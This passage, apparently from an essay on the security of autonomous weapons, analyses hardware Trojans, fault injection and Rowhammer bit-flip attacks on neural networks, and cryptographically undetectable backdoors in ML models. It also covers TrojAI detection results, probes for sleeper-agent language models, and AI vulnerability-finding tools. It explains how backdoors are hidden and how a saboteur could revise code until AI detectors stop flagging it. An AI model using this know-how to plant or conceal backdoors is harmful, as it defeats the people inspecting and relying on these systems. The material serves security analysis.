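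Actel's own design software contains traces of the feature, which is the strongest evidence that it was deliberate. The traces also make a secret addition by the factory unlikely, because a factory that altered the masks would have had no reason to mention the change in Actel's software. But a legitimate test function would leave the same traces. Skorobogatov and Woods define a backdoor as something that gives undocumented access to data that should be out of reach. The feature fits that definition whatever its purpose, so calling it a backdoor doesn't establish malice.

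The same circuit could have been designed to test chips or to spy on customers. Establishing which would take evidence from outside the circuit, such as design records, messages between engineers, or signs that somebody had used the key against a customer. On the public evidence, a poorly disclosed test function seems more likely. Either way, an enemy who captures a munition containing the chip and obtains the key may be able to copy or alter the chip's configuration, and a software update cannot remove the feature because it is part of the silicon.

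### Forcing a sound chip to compute wrongly

An attacker can make a chip give a wrong answer, even if it contains no Trojan, by disturbing its supply voltage or clock. The clock ticks at fixed intervals, and at each tick the chip's registers store whatever the gates have computed by then. Suppose the ticks are 1 nanosecond apart and the slowest calculation takes 0.9 nanoseconds. If an attacker briefly lowers the supply voltage, the gates slow down, and the calculation may take 1.1 nanoseconds. The register then stores an unfinished result. An attacker can also cause this by making one tick arrive early.

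Bulusu notes that such disturbances, called glitches, can make a small processor skip an instruction or a safety check. If the skipped instruction is the one that stops an attack outside the permitted area, the munition continues its dive. The attacker usually needs wires on the circuit board or a probe very close to it, so glitching a munition in flight is impractical. He can glitch a captured one, for instance to get past a lock on its memory. He can also practise on commercial parts, since custom-made drones often use boards that anyone can buy. Rout and Kumar give Raspberry Pi and Pixhawk as examples.

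An attacker can cause some faults without touching the hardware. In *Plundervolt* (2020), Murdock, Oswald and colleagues used software to lower the voltage of Intel processors until the chips made errors. Their program needed administrator rights, however, and an intruder with those rights on a munition could change its code instead.

Memory stores bits as tiny electrical charges that leak away, so it has to refresh them many times a second. Reading one row of cells over and over makes the neighbouring rows leak faster. If enough charge escapes before the next refresh, a 0 becomes a 1 or the reverse. An attack known as Rowhammer flips bits this way, and it requires only a program that runs on the same machine and can read its own part of the memory.

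### A cosmic ray and a chosen bit

Particles from cosmic rays also flip bits. In a 2003 election in Belgium, a candidate received 4,096 votes too many. Flipping a single bit in the vote counter can add exactly that number (2¹²), and investigators suspected a cosmic ray.

The effect of a flip on a recogniser depends on which bit it hits and how the computer stores the weights. Many networks use 16-bit floating-point numbers, which resemble scientific notation. Five of the bits hold an exponent, and changing the highest of these from 0 to 1 multiplies the number by 2¹⁶, or 65,536. A weight of 0.01 becomes about 655 and can swamp everything else the network computes. Other networks store weights as 8-bit whole numbers from −128 to 127, multiplied by a common scale. A single flip can shift such a weight by at most 128 steps.

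In *Bit-Flip Attack*, Rakin, He and Fan (2019) searched for the most damaging bit flips in 8-bit networks. For each layer, their program used the same kind of calculation as training to find the bit with the greatest influence on the loss. It tried each of these flips, kept the most damaging one and repeated the search. They simulated the flips and gave the program full access to the weights. In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) caused real flips in the memory of a graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that runs most neural networks. The networks discussed here all sort photographs into 1,000 categories, so guessing gives an accuracy of 0.1 per cent.

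| Experiment | Weights | Bits flipped | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rakin and colleagues, simulated | 8-bit whole numbers | 13 chosen, out of 93 million | 70 | 0.1 |
| Rakin and colleagues, simulated | 8-bit whole numbers | 100 random | 70 | about 69 |
| *GPUHammer*, real memory | 16-bit floating point | 1, highest exponent bit | 80 | 0.1 |
| *GPUHammer*, real memory | 16-bit floating point | 1, fraction bit | 80 | 80 |

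Choosing which bits to flip matters a great deal for 8-bit weights, but a random flip may be enough to ruin a network with floating-point weights. Rakin and colleagues found in simulation that flipping the highest exponent bit of one random weight ruined a network. A cosmic ray that flips one bit of a 16-bit weight has a 1 in 16 chance of hitting that bit. The *GPUHammer* results suggest that not every such hit ruins the network. The attackers could not pick the weight, so they moved the network to a new random place in memory for each of 50 attempts. The table shows the worst result. On average, accuracy fell by a fifth after two attempts and by over 99 per cent after eight. An attacker is more dangerous than cosmic rays here mainly because he can keep trying, while they rarely flip bits.

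*GPUHammer* assumes that the attacker can run programs on the victim's GPU, that both users' data share the same memory banks, and that error correction is off. The experiment produced only eight bit flips on one GPU model, the A6000, and none on two others. *DeepHammer* (2020) explains that each memory chip has its own set of cells that an attacker can flip, often in only one direction. An attacker using a method like Rakin's must therefore map those cells first and skip any useful bit that isn't in a cell he can flip in the direction he needs.

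That limit has since weakened considerably. Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, caused about 114,000 bit flips per gigabyte on the same GPU model, compared with 16 in the earlier experiment. The network in Rakin's test occupies about 12 megabytes. A random stretch of memory that size would contain, on average, 0.2 vulnerable bits at the old rate and about 1,300 at the new one.

All the attacks in the table destroy accuracy, which would probably leave a munition unable to recognise anything. Analysts using a decision-support system would soon notice the errors. Making the recogniser mistake the baker's truck for a target requires a more selective change. *GPUHammer* cites research that used bit flips to insert backdoors into networks, but its own experiment did not include this. Rowhammer is also a more plausible threat to a shared server that analyses intelligence than to a munition,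 which doesn't run outsiders' programs.

### What error correction can exclude

Error-correcting memory stores extra check bits with the data. GPUs like those in the experiments appear to use one byte of check bits for every 16 bytes of data. With these check bits, the memory can correct one wrong bit in a block or detect two. If three or more are wrong, it may change a correct bit by mistake and pass on false data without warning.

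This works very well against independent random flips. If a block has a one-in-a-billion chance of a flip before the next check, the chance of two flips is about 1 in 2 billion billion. One particle can upset several neighbouring cells, but designers can reduce the risk of multiple flips in one block by assigning neighbouring cells to different blocks.

Rowhammer flips are not independent in this sense, because an attacker can search for blocks with several weak cells and target them repeatedly. On four GPU models, *GPUThor* found 387 blocks with two flips and 2 with three. With error correction on, the attack crashed the A6000 about once an hour, and recovery in a cloud system can take 20 minutes. The attackers also gained administrator rights, partly because the GPU kept running for about 10 milliseconds after detecting an error. NVIDIA, which makes the GPUs, had recommended error correction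 as the main defence. It stops the earlier attack, though it slows machine-learning programs by 3 to 10 per cent, but it no longer rules out Rowhammer on these GPUs.

Keeping other people's programs off the GPU removes the access the attack needs. The munition's software can also periodically recompute a checksum of the recogniser's weights, which should reveal any number of bit flips unless the attacker has also altered the check.

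Error-correcting memory checks stored data, so it can't detect a processor that calculates wrongly. Some safety-critical chips therefore contain two processors that run the same program and compare results. A particle that hits one of them causes a mismatch. A voltage glitch may disturb both in the same way, so designers often run the second a few clock cycles behind the first. The delay doesn't help if both processors contain the same hardware Trojan.

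### What trusted manufacture and inspection can exclude

Since 2004 the Pentagon has paid for access to chip factories that it has vetted. Vetting makes it harder for an outsider to alter the masks, but it doesn't rule out a corrupt employee, a Trojan in a purchased design block or a fault in the design software. A vetted factory would still have built the disputed ProASIC3 function into the chip, because it was part of the design. Armies also depend on commercial factories, many of them in Taiwan, for the most advanced processors.

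Dissection checks only the chips that inspectors destroy. If 1 per cent of the chips in a delivery contain a Trojan and inspectors dissect 20, they have an 82 per cent chance of missing it. If an altered mask has put the Trojan in every chip, one dissection could be enough, provided the microscope can resolve the change. Dissection is therefore better at ruling out a Trojan that would disable a whole class of weapons at once than one hidden in a few altered chips meant for one customer.

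### Evidence from weapons

Counterfeit parts have reached weapons. A 2012 report by the US Senate Armed Services Committee described about 1,800 cases of suspected counterfeits in the military supply chain, covering more than a million parts. Some were in mission computers for THAAD, a missile defence system. The counterfeiters were after profit, but the cases show that unverified chips can pass through the supply chain into a missile.

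The evidence for Trojans in weapons is much weaker. Sally Adee's *The Hunt for the Kill Switch* (2008) reported speculation that a hidden backdoor in commercial chips had disabled a Syrian radar before an Israeli air raid in 2007. Nobody has publicly confirmed it, though secrecy could explain the lack of confirmed cases. States can tamper with an enemy's equipment before delivery. In September 2024, thousands of pagers bought by the Lebanese group Hezbollah exploded because Israel had hidden explosives in them, but this didn't involve altering a chip's logic.

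None of the bit-flip experiments used a weapon. The closest thing to a forced fault in the field is the microwave weapon, whose pulse can disrupt a drone's electronics from a distance. The American company Epirus said that one pulse brought down 49 drones in a demonstration in August 2025. Such a pulse disturbs many circuits at once, so it can make a drone crash, but there is no public evidence that it can make a drone attack a different target.

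## Why complexity makes planted faults hard to detect

Before a munition flies, inspectors can look for planted faults by testing it, reading its code, or examining its chips and its recogniser's weights. Complexity makes all of these checks harder. It can mean size, the number of interactions, the number of possible states, or the opacity of a learned model, and each obstructs inspection in a different way.

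### Four meanings of complexity

Large programs take a long time to check for planted faults. If a reviewer can check 200 lines of code an hour, a program of a million lines takes 5,000 hours, or about two and a half years of full-time work. Ten reviewers can finish in three months, but none of them will have read the whole program. Large programs also contain more accidental bugs, so a planted line that looks like a mistake attracts less attention.

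The number of possible interactions in a system grows faster than the number of components. A system with 20 components has 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, while one with 100 components has 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three. A saboteur can divide a fault between components so that each passes its own tests. For example, one program might write a number into an unused field of the mission file, and another might add that field to the position estimate after the satellite signal is interrupted. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) argues that the possible interactions within a complex weapon, and between it and its surroundings, are too numerous for anyone to verify its behaviour under all conditions.

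Interactions between components can cause problems even when each component works correctly. Vignard recalls two booksellers on an online marketplace whose pricing programs reacted to each other until a biology textbook that normally sold for under $40 was priced at more than $23 million. Both programs followed their rules correctly, so testing either one alone would not have revealed this. Weapons from different suppliers may also affect each other in ways that neither supplier has tested.

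A state is one complete set of values in a program's memory. Every additional bit doubles the number of possible states, so a kilobyte has 2⁸¹⁹² possible states, a number with nearly 2,500 digits. Some faults appear only in states that take time to reach, as the Patriot's clock error did. A planted fault might activate only on the third mission after an update, and testers who restart the munition before every test would never trigger it.

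A recogniser is opaque because nobody can say what any one of its weights should be, so an engineer has no correct value to compare it with. A line of navigation code is easier to check because the engineer can ask what it is for and whether it does that correctly.

A system can be complex in one of these ways and simple in the others. Ten lines of code that compare a radio message with a secret 64-bit number are short and easy to understand, but the number of possible messages is enormous. A reviewer reading the code would find the planted fault in minutes, while a tester sending random messages would almost certainly never trigger it.

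### What failure-free tests can show

Suppose a munition fails on a fraction *p* of its flights. The chance that *n* independent test flights all succeed is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect record, statisticians set this chance to 5 per cent:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

With *n* = 10,000, this gives the familiar bound of 3 in 10,000, which holds only for flights like those tested.

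Suppose the munition contains a planted fault that responds to one of the roughly 4.3 billion possible 32-bit numbers in a radio message. A million random test messages have a 0.02 per cent chance of including the trigger, and testers would need about 13 billion for a 95 per cent chance. After a million tests without a failure, the formula gives a failure rate below 3 in a million. That is correct for random messages, since only one in 4.3 billion sets off the fault, but an enemy who knows the trigger can send it deliberately.

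The tests should hardly change inspectors' estimate of the probability of sabotage either. If they initially believe there is a 1 per cent chance that the munition contains such a fault, a million clean tests should lower their estimate only to 0.9998 per cent.

Better tools use information about the program to choose inputs. Fuzzers, which generate test inputs automatically, can record which parts of a program each input reaches and concentrate on the parts not yet reached. Other tools work backwards from a comparison in the code to an input that satisfies it. If the munition compares the message directly with a stored number, such a tool may find the trigger in seconds.

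A careful saboteur would store a hash of the number instead. A hash function turns a message into a short code that is easy to compute but impractical to reverse. The munition hashes each message and compares the result with the stored code. If the secret number is too long for anyone to try every possibility, the tools can show that some code has never run, but not which message would run it. Inspectors can still reject a program with an unexplained branch.

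Even for accidental faults, testing can't establish the very low failure rates that some systems require, as NASA researchers Butler and Finelli explain in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). Civil aviation commonly sets a target of one catastrophic failure per billion hours for critical systems. Demonstrating this by testing would take about a billion hours, which is 114,000 years, or 114 years with a thousand copies running in parallel. Butler and Finelli add that using several independently written versions of the software doesn't solve the problem, because showing that they fail independently would take just as much testing.

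### What Rice's theorem forbids

Rice's theorem, published by Henry Gordon Rice in 1953, limits what a program can establish by inspecting other programs without testing them. No checking program can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether that program has a given property of behaviour, unless all programs have that property or none do.

No checker can tell, for every possible program, whether it will ever order an attack outside the permitted area. If such a checker existed, it could also tell whether any program *P* that gives no attack orders finishes or runs for ever. It would only have to check a new program that runs *P* and then orders an attack outside the area, because the new program orders the attack only if *P* finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can tell in general whether other programs finish.

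The theorem still allows engineers to prove that one particular program never orders an attack outside the area, and to build a checker that sometimes answers "don't know". An army could reject every program that gets this answer and require suppliers to write code simple enough to check. This would exclude some harmless programs, but it would not let a harmful one through if the checker is correct and the property it checks covers the harm.

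Rice's theorem concerns programs with unlimited memory. A real munition has finite memory, so a checker could in principle go through all its states, and the obstacle is how many there are. The same is true of most recognisers, which perform a fixed number of calculations on each image and then stop.

### Backdoors that cryptography can hide

Cryptography gives a different reason why inspection may fail. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes an attacker who is a contractor training a model for a customer. "Undetectable" means that no efficient algorithm can distinguish the backdoored model from one trained honestly. The paper gives two main ways to build such a backdoor, each assuming an inspector with a different level of access to the model.

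One construction uses a digital signature to hide a backdoor from inspectors who can only send inputs and see outputs. The contractor treats one part of each input as a message and another part, such as the least significant digits, as a possible signature. A small circuit beside the normal classifier checks the signature and, if it is valid, overrides the classifier with the answer the contractor wants. The model contains only the key for checking signatures. Without the contractor's secret key for producing them, an inspector can't feasibly find even one input on which the backdoored model and the original differ.

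This works for any classifier as long as there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Most cryptographers believe such functions exist, though nobody has proved it. However, Goldwasser and colleagues make no effort to hide the checking circuit, so someone who opens the model may notice it. Like the inspectors who find the hash, that person would know that something is wrong but not what triggers it.

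Their other construction hides the backdoor even from an inspector who has all the weights and the training data. It applies to a simple kind of network that classifies an input *x* by the sign of

*w*₁cos(2π(*g*₁·*x* + *b*₁)) + *w*₂cos(2π(*g*₂·*x* + *b*₂)) + …

The method draws the vectors *gᵢ* at random from a normal distribution and trains only the weights *wᵢ*. The dishonest contractor follows the prescribed method on the prescribed data but tampers with the random draws. Roughly, he chooses a secret vector *k* and draws each *gᵢ* so that *gᵢ*·*k* is close to a whole number plus one half. If he later adds *k* to an input, every cosine moves by half a cycle and changes sign. The sum therefore changes sign, and so does the answer.

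An inspector who knew *k* could spot the pattern at once. For an inspector without *k*, telling these vectors from truly random ones is at least as hard as certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Much of the encryption designed to withstand quantum computers relies on the difficulty of similar problems. Goldwasser and colleagues give a comparable result for a more common type of network, with one hidden layer, under a different assumption.

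### Replies to the undetectability result

Neither network in the stronger result resembles a modern recogniser, which has many layers and adjusts all its weights in training. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether these hidden backdoors can survive further training. The backdoor in the cosine network is also easy to copy, because an army that obtained one input before and after the contractor altered it could subtract one from the other to get *k*. *k* is a precise change to the numbers in an image, which would be hard to produce with paint on a truck.

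A customer can also guard against a backdoor without finding it. One way is to supply the random numbers used in training and demand a mathematical proof that the contractor used them. This takes much more computing than ordinary training, and it is less useful when the customer also depends on the contractor to design the training. Another way is to use randomized smoothing, the noise-based defence against adversarial inputs, which also cancels the effect of any sufficiently small backdoor change, though a contractor who knows the noise level can design a backdoor that uses a larger change.

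Retraining gives limited protection. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that anyone can rewrite a network, with little increase in size, so that it gives the same answers as before but doesn't change under ordinary gradient-based training. A customer might notice that training has no effect, but the signature backdoor would still be there.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that an attacker who can only poison labels is much weaker. Suppose the accomplice at the labelling company uses a secret rule to decide which images contain a trigger. The rule reaches the model only through his labels, so the backdoor works only if the model can learn the rule from those examples. A defender with equally many correctly labelled examples can run the same training and learn it too. A rule too hard for the defender to learn this way is therefore also too hard for the accomplice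 to plant.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the secret rule was simple, the attack and the defender's reconstruction succeeded together as the number of examples grew, but both stayed at chance when the rule was based on a hard cryptographic problem.

This argument is most useful to an army after an attack has revealed examples of the trigger. Before that, the army may have none, and the proof is about reconstructing the rule, not discovering that a backdoor exists. The argument also doesn't apply when a contractor sets the weights directly or tampers with the random numbers. The undetectability result therefore matters most when an army accepts a finished model from an untrusted supplier, and least when it trains its own model on purchased labels.

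### Detection rates in the TrojAI programme

Most attackers don't use cryptography, so detection may still work against ordinary backdoors. IARPA began its TrojAI programme in 2020 to measure how well detection works. Its testers trained clean and backdoored models, and research teams submitted software that had to tell them apart on a secret test set. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes two main approaches.

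Weight analysis calculates statistics of a model's weights and compares them with those of known clean and backdoored models. It is fast but tends to work less well on larger models. A small network needs noticeable changes to individual weights to hold a backdoor, whereas in a large one many tiny changes can have the same effect. Trigger inversion searches for a small pattern that makes many different inputs produce the same answer. An unusually small one may be the trigger.

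The main measure was the AUC, the chance that the detection software gives a random backdoored model a higher suspicion score than a random clean one. Guessing would score 0.5, and perfect separation would score 1.0. The table shows one team's results for weight analysis and the best listed results for trigger inversion.

| Models tested | Weight analysis | Trigger inversion |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers, February 2021 | – | 0.93 |
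| Object detectors, February 2023 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Game-playing agents, July 2023 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Malware detectors, November 2023 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Network traffic classifiers, February 2024 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Language models, April 2024 | – | 1.00 |

Object detectors are the closest to a munition's recogniser. If the scores of clean and backdoored models follow normal distributions of equal width, an AUC of 0.93 means that a threshold that wrongly flags 5 per cent of clean models catches about 67 per cent of backdoored ones, not 93 per cent. Suppose an army screens 10,000 models and 100 have a backdoor. The software would flag 67 of these and miss 33. It would also flag 495 clean models, so a flagged model would have only a 12 per cent chance of being backdoored.

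The perfect score on language models came from an easy test. Each trigger was a fixed sequence of words with a fixed response, and it had to work more than 95 per cent of the time. The programme's testers later tried the four best detectors on 12 models with less reliable triggers, and at worst they did little better than guessing. In an earlier test with question-answering models, though, weaker triggers lowered the typical AUC by less than 0.05. A less reliable backdoor could still be useful to an enemy who can try it on many munitions.

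Many detectors also worked well only on the type of model their designers had tuned them for. Some detectors designed for one round of image classifiers did poorly on the next, although one team's later versions carried over better. An army wouldn't know which type of backdoor to prepare for.

Clean models caused false alarms because they sometimes learn shortcuts that behave like backdoors. A model that has seen cows mainly on grass, for example, may rely on the grass to recognize cows. Reese and colleagues call these shortcuts "natural" trojans. An enemy who discovers one can use it like a planted trigger, so it is useful for defenders to find them, but their presence doesn't show that anyone tampered with the model.

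Removing a backdoor was harder still for language models. The programme scored each repair by multiplying the share of the attack's success that it eliminated by the share of the model's normal ability that it preserved. One method scored 0.94 on image classifiers. The best entry on language models scored 0.52, not far above what appears to have been the organisers' sample entry, which scored 0.45. Reese and colleagues call complete removal an unsolved problem and list models with more than 7 billion parameters among the areas that need more work.

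Backdoors may be easier to detect by monitoring a model while it runs. The TrojAI testers trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, on the internal signals of 40 backdoored language models. The median AUC for recognising an active backdoor was 0.993. Anthropic's *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024) had also reported a figure above 0.99. But the TrojAI probes learned from examples that contained the real trigger, which a defender wouldn't normally have. Anthropic's probes didn't need such examples, but Anthropic had built the backdoored models itself and cautions that deception that arises naturally might look different inside a model.

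### When operators lose their warning signs

If inspection before use misses a planted fault, an operator may still notice the weapon behaving strangely. Vignard points out that this is less likely when the weapon is out of contact for a long time, because its operators can't tell whether it is still working correctly. An adversary also has more time to find and exploit a weakness. If someone at headquarters discovers the weakness during the mission, the operators may have no way to repair the software, recall the weapon or shut it down.

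According to Scharre, the damage a failing weapon can do depends partly on how long it takes a human to correct it. A munition that flies for half an hour can fail only for that long, while an underwater vehicle on a three-month patrol could go uncorrected for much longer. Long missions also reduce the number of realistic tests, since ten full patrols by one such vehicle would take two and a half years.

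Operators who are in contact with the weapon may still fail to notice that something is wrong. Learned systems sometimes find good solutions that no human expected, such as a move by the Go program AlphaGo in 2016 that experts at first found baffling. Vignard warns that operators who get used to such surprises will have "one less metric" for recognising a malfunction or an attack.

Suppose one munition in 1,000 has a planted fault, and half of those make an unexplained turn. If healthy munitions make such a turn on only one flight in 1,000, a turn raises the probability of a planted fault from 0.1 per cent to about 33 per cent, and the operator should abort. If healthy munitions with more complex software make such a turn on one flight in ten, it raises the probability to only 0.5 per cent, so the operator can reasonably ignore it. Software that records its reasons for each turn could restore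 some of the turn's value as a warning, provided the planted fault can't falsify the record.

### AI tools that find vulnerabilities

Planted faults may be easier to detect than this section has suggested so far, because AI systems now find weaknesses in large programs far faster than people can. In the August 2025 final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, seven teams entered systems that searched and repaired widely used open-source software without human help. DARPA reported that the systems found 54 of the vulnerabilities its organisers had inserted, more than three-quarters of the total, and repaired 43. They also found 18 vulnerabilities that were already in the software. The average cost per task was about $152.

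In March 2026, Anthropic and Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, reported that the general-purpose model Claude Opus 4.6 had found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox in two weeks. In April, Mozilla said that one new release of Firefox fixed 271 vulnerabilities found with a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic reported that this model also found a flaw that had been in the operating system OpenBSD for 27 years, and another in a line of the video software FFmpeg that automated tests had run five million times without exposing the problem. A test can run a flawed line and still miss the flaw if it never supplies the values that make the line fail.

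These results were reported by the developer and a partner, but software maintainers can check the reported vulnerabilities themselves. The results weaken the claim that large programs are too big for anyone to examine. Human reviewers tire after about 200 lines, but models don't, and an army can run thousands of copies of a model at once.

### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

Attackers can use the same tools. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 turned known Firefox flaws into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, more than 99 per cent of the vulnerabilities the model had found were still unpatched.

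Suppose a munition's code contains 20 vulnerabilities, and the defender and attacker each have a tool with an 80 per cent chance of finding each one. The defender searches first and repairs whatever he finds. If the tools miss vulnerabilities independently, the attacker still has a 97 per cent chance of finding at least one that the defender missed. If both tools miss the same vulnerabilities, the attacker finds none of those that remain. The defender therefore gains by using several different tools, including the ones the attacker is likely to have.

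The defender of a weapon also has the source code and can search it before delivery, while the enemy may have to capture a munition first. But military updates are slow and can take months to test. AI tools should therefore help an army that searches new software before delivery, but they may help the attacker first when weapons are already in service.

### Whether AI tools can find planted faults

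The organisers of DARPA's contest planted its vulnerabilities, but these resembled programmers' usual mistakes, most of which produce a clear sign, such as a crash. A line of code that shifts the position estimate by 400 metres inside enemy borders causes no crash. To recognise it as a fault, a tool needs a description of what the navigation code is supposed to do.

AI models can compare code with a written description of its purpose, and a condition that depends on the enemy's borders would look suspicious to any careful reader. But inspectors may have only the binary. In February 2026 the software company Quesma published a test in which AI models searched binaries for hidden backdoors. The best, Claude Opus 4.6, found 49 per cent of them, and most of the models raised many false alarms on clean programs. Newer models may well do better, but the backdoors in the test were fairly obvious,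 and a saboteur can run the same models on his own code and revise it until they no longer flag it.

AI tools' successes with code carry over less well to learned recognisers, because a model that reads code relies on the meaning of each line, and weights have no such meaning. AI tools can automate the search for triggers, but they face the same false alarms and natural trojans as the TrojAI teams. The cryptographic limits also apply to every efficient algorithm, including any that an AI system invents.

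Whether an AI tool can help find a fault planted in a chip depends on where the saboteur made the change. Engineers describe a circuit in a language similar to program code, and an AI tool can search that description for an unexplained trigger. A change to the masks used to print the circuit at the factory doesn't appear in the description, so inspectors would still have to examine the finished chip under a microscope.

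## Does greater capability make autonomous weapons insecure?

A weapon that understands its surroundings better should make fewer mistakes, but it may also need more complex software, which is harder to check. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems, the Frame Problem and Computer Security*, the philosopher Klincewicz (2015) used this tension to argue against deploying autonomous weapons at all. He was answering the American roboticist Ronald Arkin, who believes that machines could obey the laws of war better than soldiers do.

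### The ethical governor

Frightened or exhausted soldiers sometimes kill civilians or disobey orders. Arkin expects that robots may eventually treat people on the battlefield more humanely than people treat each other. Klincewicz acknowledges that if Arkin is right, armies might have a moral duty to replace soldiers with robots.

Arkin's proposed safeguard is the ethical governor, a program between a weapon's control software and its trigger that blocks unlawful attacks. He named it after the device that keeps a steam engine from running too fast. Whenever the control software wants to fire, the governor goes through these steps:

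1. It turns data from the sensors and the mission plan into statements that are true or false, such as "the target is near a cultural landmark".
2. It compares these statements with a list of prohibitions from the laws of war and the mission's rules, and blocks the attack if any prohibition applies.
3. It checks whether at least one rule requires an attack, such as an order to engage enemy convoys, and otherwise blocks it.
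4. It searches for the weapon and release point that would do the least harm to civilians and buildings, and blocks the attack if even that harm is too great for the importance of the target.

Arkin's team tested a prototype in simulation. When a drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral, the governor blocked the attack because the cemetery counted as a cultural landmark. In another test, the drone found a convoy between a hospital and an apartment building, with a taxi nearby. The governor chose a release point that spared both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi. These tests assumed that the drone had already identified the convoy, the buildings and the taxi correctly. The science writer Hyman reports that Arkin didn't know whether the Pentagon would use the design.

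### Dennett's robots

Klincewicz objects that the governor's design presupposes a solution to the hardest part of the job, which is working out what matters in a given situation. Philosophers call this the frame problem. Wheeler (2008), in *Cognition in Context*, defines it as the difficulty of explaining how "non-magical systems" can respond to whatever is relevant in their context.

Dennett's *Cognitive Wheels* (1984) illustrates the problem with three robots. R1 learns that its spare battery is in a room with a time bomb. The battery is on a wagon, so R1 pulls the wagon out, but the bomb is on the wagon too and blows R1 up. The designers then build R1D1, which works out the side effects of an action before acting. The bomb explodes while R1D1 is still deducing that moving the wagon won't change the colour of the walls. The last robot, R2D1, can also sort relevant consequences from irrelevant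 ones, but the bomb explodes while it is still identifying the irrelevant ones.

Klincewicz concludes that a weapon will never act if it examines every consequence, and will act rashly if it examines too few. A chess program avoids this problem because the rules define every possible move, but nobody can list every possible move on a battlefield. Klincewicz adds that before a weapon can reason about a hospital, its software has to represent the hospital. Dennett gives his robots symbols for the wagon and the room, and Klincewicz thinks Arkin's examples take a similar shortcut.

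### Klincewicz's argument

Klincewicz's argument has six premises:

1. To obey the laws of war, an autonomous weapon must represent the scene around it and judge what is relevant.
2. Software that can do this will be enormously complex.
3. More complex software has more bugs.
4. Bugs create vulnerabilities.
5. Enemies will exploit these vulnerabilities, whatever protection the army adds.
6. The harm from hijacked weapons far outweighs the benefit of weapons that obey the rules.

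He concludes that the moral case for deploying such weapons fails, and that the only workable way to limit the risk is never to deploy them. He also sees a conflict in the Pentagon's 2012 directive, which requires autonomous weapons both to minimise unintended attacks and to have safeguards against tampering. He thinks software good enough to avoid unintended attacks would be too complex to protect. But he reads the directive as calling for "un-hackable" weapons, which goes beyond its wording.

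Klincewicz asks readers to assume that engineers will overcome today's technical limits, yet he treats insecure software as a limit that will remain. A reader who grants that a machine could have a soldier's judgement might also grant that engineers could secure it. He therefore needs evidence that insecurity is unavoidable, not just common.

### Whether lawful weapons must judge relevance

Some weapons can leave most judgements of relevance to people. In a chapter for a paper from UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, Arkin compares a lethal robot to a soldier whose superiors give him a mission and who may use force only to support it. The loitering munition's crew has already judged the depot a lawful target, so the munition only has to recognise one model of truck.

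Klincewicz (2018), in *Autonomous weapon systems, asymmetrical warfare, and myths*, considers only mobile machines that could eventually replace soldiers. He excludes stationary gun turrets, missile defence systems, mines and autonomous missiles, so his argument doesn't cover most of the autonomous weapons that armies have used so far.

Weapons with such limited judgement are also less able to spare civilians. If the baker drives his old army truck into the depot to deliver bread, the munition will attack him. To spare him, it would have to detect that he is unloading bread and infer that he is a civilian, which is the kind of judgement Klincewicz has in mind.

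He is less convincing when he treats a weapon that never finishes computing a decision as an ethical failure. Dennett's robots are destroyed because the bomb is on a timer, but a weapon that can't decide in time can usually hold its fire, as Arkin's governor does by default. Holding fire may make the weapon useless, but it doesn't break any rule. Delay is more dangerous when the weapon is protecting people from an incoming missile.

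### What learned perception changes

Klincewicz expected that a machine able to judge relevance would need many search algorithms, each designed for one kind of situation, such as a hostage crisis or fighting in a forest. He says in a note that he doesn't explicitly consider solutions based on machine learning. Learned models have since become the usual way to recognise objects and answer questions about everyday situations. A current language model that reads Dennett's story will usually suggest taking the bomb off the wagon first. However, the story is well known, so the model may have learned the answer from its training data. Spotting an equally important detail in live video of a street battle is much harder.

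Most of a learned model's complexity is in its parameters. The program that runs the model repeats a few operations, mainly multiplication and addition. A larger model has more parameters but needs hardly any more code, so its size adds little risk of bugs such as buffer overflows. In 2023 the programmer Andrej Karpathy published a program of about 700 lines that can run a language model with 7 billion parameters. For convenience, developers often run their models with general machine-learning libraries, which have more than a million lines of code and do contain bugs.

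Greater capability therefore doesn't have to mean more bugs of the kind Klincewicz describes. But the model's weights have weaknesses too, and an attacker can exploit them with a printed patch or a backdoor even if the code has no bugs. This doesn't give the attacker control of the computer, but it may still make the weapon attack the wrong truck. Klincewicz's argument could be revised to rest on these weaknesses instead of on bugs.

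Better perception can also remove a weakness. The munition in the spoofing example attacks the village because it checks its location only by coordinates. If it could recognise houses and a church, it might detect that it isn't over a supply depot. The attacker would then have to deceive the camera as well as the satellite receiver.

### Program size and exposed code

Klincewicz cites a 1990 study by Khoshgoftaar and Munson for a "strong correlation" between complexity and bugs. He also lists accidents, including the Patriot clock fault, overdoses from the Therac-25 radiation machine and the explosion of an Ariane 5 rocket that reused old code. None of these involved an attacker, and the Patriot error was in one of the simpler parts of the software, the conversion of a clock count into seconds.

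A longer program normally has more bugs in total, but the size of its parts is a poor guide to where they are. *Quantitative Analysis of Faults and Failures in a Complex Software System* (Fenton and Ohlsson, 2000) found that a small number of modules in a large telecommunications system contained most of the faults, but neither their size nor their complexity explained this. The modules with the most faults in testing were among those with the fewest in later use.

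The evidence on vulnerabilities is also mixed. In *Searching for a Needle in a Haystack*, Zimmermann, Nagappan and Williams (2010) tested whether complexity and similar measures could predict which parts of Windows Vista were vulnerable. The parts these measures flagged were usually vulnerable, but the measures missed most of the vulnerable parts.

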